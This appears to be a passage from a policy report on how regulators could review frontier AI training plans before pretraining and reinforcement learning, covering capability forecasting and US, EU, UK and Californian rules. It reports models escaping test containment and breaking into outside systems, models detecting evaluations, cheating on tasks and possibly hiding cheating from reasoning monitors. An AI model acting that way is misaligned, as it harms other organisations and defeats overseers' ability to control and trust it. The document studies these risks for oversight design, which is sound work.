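Containment means preventing a model from reaching systems it has no permission to use. This matters long before release, as OpenAI found in 2026. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That month OpenAI also learned that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. The name of an invented target also happened to match a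 real web address.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Even so, on 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's emergency stop also failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

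Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company now uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. Its *Control Room* presents a central stop system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

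Adding these protections late disrupted OpenAI's research. In August, the company had to go through its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart, and many jobs involving its Astra model stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A developer that had planned for these protections from the start could have avoided some of the delay.

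It is less clear that a regulator would have prevented the incidents. Irregular presumably stated in its plan that the models would have no internet access, and an official reading it would have had no reason to object, because the fault was in the set-up. Consultation would have helped only if the regulator had also asked how Irregular would check that the connection was off, or had sent someone to check.

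The models in these incidents were also taking actions, such as running code, during evaluation or reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model only predicts text, so it has few opportunities to attack anything. Larkfield would need its containment plan before reinforcement learning, which might start several months after pretraining began. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make its proposed safety documents for that stage as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

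### How well developers can forecast a model

Developers and regulators could agree on a complete plan before training only if they had a fairly good idea of what the finished model will be able to do. One thing developers can forecast well is how accurately the model will predict text. They measure this with pretraining loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that come next.

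OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also used smaller models to forecast how GPT-4 would do on some programming problems. Other abilities were less predictable. On a test of judging whether a past gamble was wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 did much better than all of them.

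Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure that all developers could use in common safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds for Anthropic that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning.

That omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. If a regulator examined only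 Larkfield's pretraining plan, Larkfield could keep that plan modest and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Loss can also surprise outsiders. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on behalf of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a typical model gave the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

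A forecast that extended the old trend in January 2026 would have been badly wrong. OpenAI was better placed to make one because it knew about its new methods and could try them on small models first. A regulator that wants to judge a developer's forecast would therefore need to see those small experiments, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

Broader measures of capability did not show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, two models with equal loss could perform very differently when allowed to work for longer.

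### How fast the models change, and how hard that is to measure

A regulator will care more about what people can do with the model than about its loss. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

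At that pace, if Larkfield finished its model nine months after writing its plan, the best models would by then complete tasks five to six times as long. A test that was hard for every model in March could be too easy by December to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

Experienced forecasters find this difficult. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too low. But METR's November figure of 27 hours was within the original range, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. The measurements were also very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour model ran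 from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the trend is more reliable than the individual scores. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent whatever the assumptions. But a model's own time horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the human times were unusually fast or slow. If Larkfield promised to pause when its model reached 40 hours, an error of that size means that a model at exactly 40 hours might measure 17 or 92.

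Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AI might eventually help by writing new tests as fast as the models improve, but it couldn't do so in METR's November study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

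Progress may also be speeding up inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, a nine-month project could bring about 12 to 27 months of progress at the old pace. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

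### Tools and test awareness

A finished model can also gain abilities without further training. If Larkfield connects its model to a search engine, the model can read the virus papers that the filter removed. If a customer connects it to laboratory equipment, it may pose a danger that the evaluation plan didn't cover. Larkfield can list the tools it expects to provide, but it will probably change the list several times before release.

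Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. That model dates from early 2025, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at this.

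Suppose Larkfield and its regulator agree on 50 scenarios that give the model a chance to cheat, and it cheats in none of them. If the scenarios look like tests, the model might still cheat in real work. They could not have known before training which scenarios would be realistic enough, because that depends on what the trained model can recognise.

A plan can deal with this by guaranteeing testers access as well as naming particular tests. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered questions about whether the results might be misleading, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers increased its confidence in the results.

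Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is honest, and that depends partly on training. If Larkfield's reinforcement learning penalises the model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI designs its training to reduce this risk (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Larkfield would have to make the same choice before reinforcement learning begins, though the benefit comes much later, when someone tests the model.

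### Sorting Larkfield's plan

Ten items in Larkfield's plan could be sorted as follows.

| Item | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Virus filter, and the check on what it missed | Before pretraining | The model cannot reliably forget |
| Removal of the 600 test questions | Before pretraining | New questions are expensive |
| Data centre and basic protection of the weights | Before pretraining | Moving a run is impractical |
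| Containment and emergency stop | Before reinforcement learning | The model starts to take actions |
| Whether training penalises what the model writes in its reasoning | Before reinforcement learning | Testers will rely on that reasoning |
| Checkpoint tests and expected scores | Provisionally, then revise | Forecasts will often be wrong |
| Amount of monitoring and extra security | Provisionally, then revise | The need depends on capability |
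| Pass mark for the study of novices | Provisionally, then fix before the study | The comparison may change |
| Tasks and tools in the study of novices | Once the model exists | They depend on what it can do |
| Safeguards for release | Once the model exists | They depend on the test results |

Five of the ten items need an answer before a stage of training begins, but only three of those five need one before pretraining. Larkfield would therefore do better to consult the regulator twice, once before each stage, than to hold one large consultation at the start. If the regulator demanded all ten answers at the first meeting, half of them would be little more than guesses.

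The provisional items are useful only if both sides agree what would reopen them. The FDA's predetermined change control plans do something similar for AI-enabled devices. Suppose that each of Larkfield's 600 questions has four possible answers, so that guessing would score 25 per cent. Because of the filter, Larkfield expects the model to score between 30 and 40 per cent halfway through pretraining. Its plan might say:

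> If the model scores above 45 per cent at any checkpoint, we will stop the run, tell the regulator within two days, and look for dangerous papers that the filter missed. We will not continue until we have explained the result or moved to the stricter security level.

The model scores 52 per cent. With 600 questions, chance alone would rarely shift the score by more than about 4 points, so Larkfield has to take the result seriously. It may find that a large collection of papers in another language got past the filter. It can then return to a checkpoint from before the model saw them and continue with clean data, which wastes a few weeks of computing. Without the forecast, 52 per cent might have looked unremarkable, and Larkfield might have discovered the gap in the filter only after spending the whole training budget.

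*Certified Safe* suggests a similar arrangement and argues that it would encourage honest forecasts, because a developer would pay for security it doesn't need if its forecast was too high and risk a pause if it was too low. A developer could still try to avoid both by giving a very wide range, such as 25 to 90 per cent, which would almost never be wrong. The regulator would therefore have to ask for the evidence behind the range and require Larkfield's security to match the top of it.

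The pass mark, a rise of less than 10 percentage points in novices' success rate, is the most debatable entry. It must be fixed before the first participant starts work, because Larkfield will be much more tempted to choose a number the model can meet once it can see the results. There is a good argument for fixing it even earlier, before training, since a company that has just spent a billion dollars on a model will already be tempted. But there may be honest reasons to change the number after training begins. The comparison group uses an ordinary search engine, and if search engines start giving much better AI-written answers while Larkfield trains its model, that group will do better too. The model might then add only 6 points, even though novices who use it are just as dangerous as before. Larkfield and the regulator could guard against this by also limiting the success rate of the novices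 who use the model, whatever the other group achieves.

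## What AI developers now tell governments, and when

Larkfield wants a regulator's opinion on its virus filter before pretraining, and on its containment plan before reinforcement learning. As of December 2026, no government has a formal procedure for giving either opinion. Developers tell governments a good deal, but mostly about models they have already trained. When they report earlier, the government usually has no duty to reply.

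### Reports on planned training in the United States

The US government came closest to asking about training plans in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report any very large model they were training or planning to train. They also had to explain how they protected the training run and the model's weights, and hand over their safety test results.

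The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to do that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter any training above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Larkfield would have reported its March run by the end of the previous year, early enough to change the plan. Officials could then have asked how it guarded its data centre, but Larkfield would have had no right to ask them whether 100 people per group was enough.

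President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. The arrangement was a form of notification, and it ended too soon to show whether the reports would have been useful to officials.

### The European Union's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models so capable that their failures or misuse could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

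The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that the model will meet it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run starts.

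Suppose that on 1 February Larkfield's managers approve a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, to begin on 1 March. Larkfield must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. If the managers approve the run and start it the same day, the notice can arrive two weeks into training. If they plan a run just below the threshold and decide in June to extend it past the threshold, the two weeks start in June. The deadline depends on when Larkfield knows the run will cross the threshold, so the Commission may receive the notice before training starts or well into it.

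Larkfield can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission's decision determines which rules apply to the model, but not whether Larkfield's filter is good enough.

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed the part on safety, though Meta declined. A signatory must write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and give a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, for instance after a certain amount of computing. It also defines levels of risk and estimates when the company's models will reach the next level.

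That resembles the part of Larkfield's plan that covers checkpoints and expected scores. But the AI Office does not approve the framework before training, and the run may already be under way four weeks after the notice. A detailed report on the model itself is due around the time of release. The code lists filtering the training data as a possible safety measure, but the company decides whether to use it.

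Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also provides for something close to a binding agreement. If the Commission is worried about a systemic risk, it can open talks with the developer, who may offer to take measures. The Commission can make those promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In principle, Larkfield could promise a stricter filter for its next model this way. But the talks start from a concern about a risk, so a developer cannot request them just to get a plan checked, whereas a drug company can request a special protocol assessment from the FDA.

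### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. This exemption lets laboratories experiment without first proving that each experiment complies with the law. It became controversial after AI models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, because a broad reading of it would put much of that testing outside the Commission's authority.

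In October 2026 the news site The Next Web reported, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption covers such testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The plain words of the exemption support the lawyers. The Act's preamble also states that the duties on models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely internally, if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights.

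There are two good arguments against reading the exemption so broadly that the law ignores everything before a model's release. First, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into another company's computers has certainly reached the real world, although the Act's definition of such testing seems to be written for planned trials. Second, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model *will* meet the condition, and that duty would make little sense under the broad reading.

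The notification argument is stronger for a model the developer plans to sell than for a research model that never leaves the company, though the research model could be just as dangerous during training. If the broad reading is accepted, the Commission could learn of Larkfield's training run in February and still have no power to act on poor containment until the model went on sale.

### Advice in regulatory sandboxes

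The AI Act does offer advice before training, but to a different group of companies. It requires each EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. A sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company can develop, train and test an AI product before selling it. The company and the national authority agree on a plan, and the authority advises the company on how to meet the law's requirements.

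A company that wants to screen job applicants with AI could ask the authority whether its training data includes enough older applicants, and the authority could tell it to collect more before training. When the company's time in the sandbox ends, the authority writes a report on what the company did, and the bodies that later check the product must take that report into account in the company's favour. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act for breaches during the sandbox, but it must still pay for any harm it causes others. Small companies can generally take part for free.

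This gives a company more protection than the European Medicines Agency's non-binding advice. But the sandboxes mainly serve products built for a particular use, which national authorities supervise, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Larkfield could enter a sandbox with a medical assistant built on its model, but it would already have trained the model by then.

The authority would also have little basis for judging Larkfield's virus filter. The Act requires training data for products such as recruitment software to represent the people concerned, but it sets no standard for how many dangerous papers a frontier model's training data may contain.

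### California's reports on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Larkfield becomes a frontier developer under the law when it starts a large run, but it does not have to tell the state that it has done so.

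The law also covers models used inside the company, which release rules miss. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also describe in their frameworks how they handle the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

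*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers who act too soon may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government can then check their claims.

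California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to get fuller information on serious incidents, improve its ability to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They know the subject well, but one has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives the reports, and both organizations have a stake in the subject. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

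Reports on internal use could be more useful for Larkfield's next model than for its current one. If the state learns in July that a model tried to get around its monitoring, it has time to consider what that means for the training run planned for the following spring. But SB 53 doesn't give the state power to stop that run or require it to comment on the plan.

### Federal tests before release

At the federal level, developers deal mainly with CAISI, the testing centre at the standards agency NIST. Its name has changed twice since 2023. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, which NIST shortens to CAISSI. The order gave the new term the same definition that American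 law already used for the old one.

The centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research and testing of models before and after release. The centre already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. It needs a model or an early version of one to test, so these agreements mainly produce advice on existing systems, though a company can use what it learns when it plans its next model.

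Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate review of models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to create a classified test and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are covered, and that the government asks their developers for up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model.

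The government originally proposed a period of 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed the signing because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, and then cut the period to 30 days. Either period would come after training. In 30 days a developer could improve its monitoring or fix a weak safeguard, but it could not retrain a frontier model on cleaner data.

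Because the American test is classified, it also limits how much a developer can prepare: one that hasn't seen the test cannot compare a training plan with it. A company that asks the European Medicines Agency about an asthma trial can first read the agency's published guideline. The American test covers hacking, so it would not help Larkfield with its study of dangerous laboratory work.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments while the government keeps the final decision. That would add an outside opinion at about the same point in the model's life.

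The government finished its framework for these reviews on 1 August, the sixtieth day. The decision came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret, so a new developer could not find out what participation would involve (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

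### Voluntary review and delayed releases

The order explicitly creates no licence and, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, disclaims any authority to require permission for developing or distributing models. The review therefore falls short of authorisation. It combines notification with government testing, and companies can decline both.

Officials held back several models that summer by other means. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found it had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

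For those companies, the result was much like authorisation. It may have been harder to plan for than a licence, because a licensing law would normally state what the developer must show and how long the government has to decide. If Larkfield expected such a restriction, it would have strong reason to ask officials about its model before paying for training. But there is no published procedure for doing so, and an official's informal reassurance in February might no longer be reliable by September.

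### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

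- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

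Unlike most current American arrangements, the accord covers training directly, but the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company even to notify the government of a planned run. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

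The outside auditor could still give Larkfield early advice. If the auditor checks the virus filter before pretraining, Larkfield gets an independent opinion in time to change how it trains the model, which it would not get from an audit that only checks controls on the finished model. Under the four layers, the company decides when the audit happens.

### Britain's place in the queue

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has long focused on testing models in the weeks before release. In its October 2026 paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the institute argues that risks now emerge during development. That is a good reason to start earlier, because a model that attacks another company's systems during an evaluation has done its damage before any pre-release review begins.

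The institute cannot insist on starting earlier, because it depends on the developers for access. That access is fragile even for finished models. In the autumn the institute lost it for 17 days after the White House reportedly asked to see new models first. Suppose Larkfield finishes a model on 1 September and wants to release it on 10 October. The institute would have nearly six weeks for its tests if it started at the same time as American officials, but only nine days if it had to wait 30 days for them to finish.

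This kind of queue would do less harm before training, because the two governments could read the same data plan at the same time and neither would need a copy of a dangerous model. But training plans are commercially sensitive, so a developer might be as reluctant to share them with a foreign government as the White House was to share models.

### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Anthropic has shown that a developer can postpone training. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it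 was not satisfied by January.

Some reports described this as a delay to a release. Anthropic had also held models back at other points, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had postponed the general release of some new models because the filters meant to catch misuse were not good enough, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it also planned to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future ones more capable.

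No regulator appears to have been involved in the pretraining delay. Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own decision, and news reports mention no request, review or advice from a government. Anthropic decided what was wrong, how long to wait and what would count as enough progress. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it judged these well.

The European Medicines Agency takes about 40 days to give advice when it holds no meeting. A regulator that fast could have used the six weeks before January to answer questions about Anthropic's security and data plans, if the company had prepared the questions in advance.

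Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. This is weak evidence about whether companies would wait for a regulator, since Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could end it at any time.

### Where a developer could ask for advice

The arrangements differ both in when they apply and in how tightly they bind the developer.

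| Arrangement | When it applies | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Before and during training | Notification | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU notice of systemic risk | Within two weeks of knowing, sometimes before training | Notification | Compulsory |
| EU code of practice | During development and around release | Notification | Voluntary way to comply |
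| EU sandboxes | Before a product goes on sale | Advice under an agreed plan | Voluntary, for AI products |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use, release and incidents | Notification and publication | Compulsory |
| CAISI agreements | Mostly before and after release | Testing and non-binding advice | Voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Notification and testing | Voluntary |
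| White House Accord | Training and deployment | Company's own checks | Voluntary |
| AISI's testing | Mostly before release | Testing and non-binding advice | Voluntary |

Only the sandboxes offer formal advice on plans before training, and they were not designed for frontier models. Larkfield would have to look for informal help.

Larkfield could send its data plan to the Commission with its notice in February and ask for comments. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 encourage close informal cooperation while a company trains a model with systemic risk. But the guidelines don't list the questions the AI Office will answer, set a deadline or promise a written reply. Larkfield might also hesitate to show a weak plan to the Commission, which can fine it. Drug companies accept a similar risk when they consult the European Medicines Agency, but they know in advance what they will get in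 return.

AISI and CAISI might give better technical answers. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how the two bodies had tested their safeguards and found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. The same experts could read an evaluation plan before training if Larkfield asks and they have time, but neither body could speak for a regulator.

Private evaluators may see plans earliest. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes placing evaluators inside companies among the principles that legislation should adopt. An evaluator with that access might notice a gap in a virus filter while staff could still fix it. But the evaluator would be there at the company's invitation and could not tell the company what the government will require.

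NIST is also preparing general guidance. In November it published a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. Larkfield's study of novices is this kind of measurement. Larkfield could read the draft before its March run and correct some mistakes without consulting anyone, but it would still not know whether a regulator would accept a 10-point pass mark.

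## Proposals for consultation before training, and what they would cost

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed plan for involving a regulator before training. It proposes a new US agency, the Federal AI Administration. Developers would need its permission before training a very large model and again before deploying it.

Consultation would start while the developer was still deciding what to build. It would talk informally with officials about which features it could later show to be safe. Suppose Larkfield wants its next model to operate laboratory robots. Officials might warn that nobody has a good safety test for this, and Larkfield could then drop the feature or start work on a test a year before it needs one. These conversations would resemble the European Medicines Agency's scientific advice, but without the formal questions and written answers.

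Larkfield would then report how much computing power it planned to use. If the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, it would have to submit a Training Authorization Application. The application's five parts cover the model, the timetable, the checkpoint predictions, safety measures and security. Larkfield would have to say where it meant to deploy the model and how many operations each stage of training would use. Its safety measures would need a margin in case the model turned out somewhat more capable than expected.

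A board of officials and independent experts would examine the application, more closely if the developer was new to the process or the design was unusual. The board would concentrate on the predictions and would probably reject an application if it could not verify the reasoning behind them. Developers are weakest at forecasting, so the plan allows for mistakes. If a checkpoint fell outside the predicted range, Larkfield would have to revise its later predictions. The board could demand more security, and it could pause the run in an extreme case, such as a model matching the best in the world a third of the way through training.

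While training ran, the agency would write the requirements for release and Larkfield would plan a test for each one. Since training takes months, writing the requirements then need not delay the release. Aviation rules show how precise such requirements can be. An airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. If Larkfield's checkpoints suggested that the finished model would browse the internet unaided, the agency might require it to obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers while looking reassuring, and suggests that early versions rely more on broad principles.

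### Notification that grows into permission

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies at first only have to notify the government before a frontier training run. As models became more capable, the government could also ask for a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants have to write similar documents. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

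The gradual start gives officials time to read real plans before anyone asks them to approve one. But a government can stop after the first stage or even reverse it. The American reporting duty of 2023 lasted less than 15 months.

Belfield also considers how a government would catch companies that hide training runs. Access to advanced chips could depend on taking part in the scheme. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip busy with a secret run might fail to respond in time, so the auditors would learn that it was in use but not what it was computing.

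### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, they would require:

- a risk assessment every time a company starts training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- testing by government agencies or by organisations they license
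- evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a "speed limit", such as a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build later ones
- some control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the suggested waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

Amodei would also let the government block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, which called for a power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. His proposal is still weaker than authorisation, because if officials did not respond to Larkfield's plans, Larkfield could train under Amodei's scheme but not under the one in *Certified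 Safe*.

None of the five principles gives a developer the right to an answer, and under them a risk assessment could reach the government on the day training starts. Officials can help improve Larkfield's virus filter only if they receive the assessment weeks earlier and someone replies to it.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone outside the company decides.

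Pachocki's proposal for common standards based on pretraining loss is one way of setting such limits. As Kaplan explains, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. This could work well with early consultation, because loss is fairly easy to forecast. If Larkfield expected its March run to cross the next limit, it could ask the regulator the previous autumn whether its monitoring was good enough.

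OpenAI's request to Congress in September had focused on a later stage than training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment.

### Where drug approval is a poor model

Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that governments could simply copy drug approval. A tablet is a definite product, but in AI the product might be the pretrained model, the version after post-training, or a chatbot with a search engine attached. Regulators can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a kind of AI disaster that has never happened. Harm from AI may also spread well beyond the people who use it. In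 addition, one company may pretrain a model, another retrain it and a third sell the product.

They do not reject approval altogether. They recommend that governments experiment, learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which could make approval more workable later.

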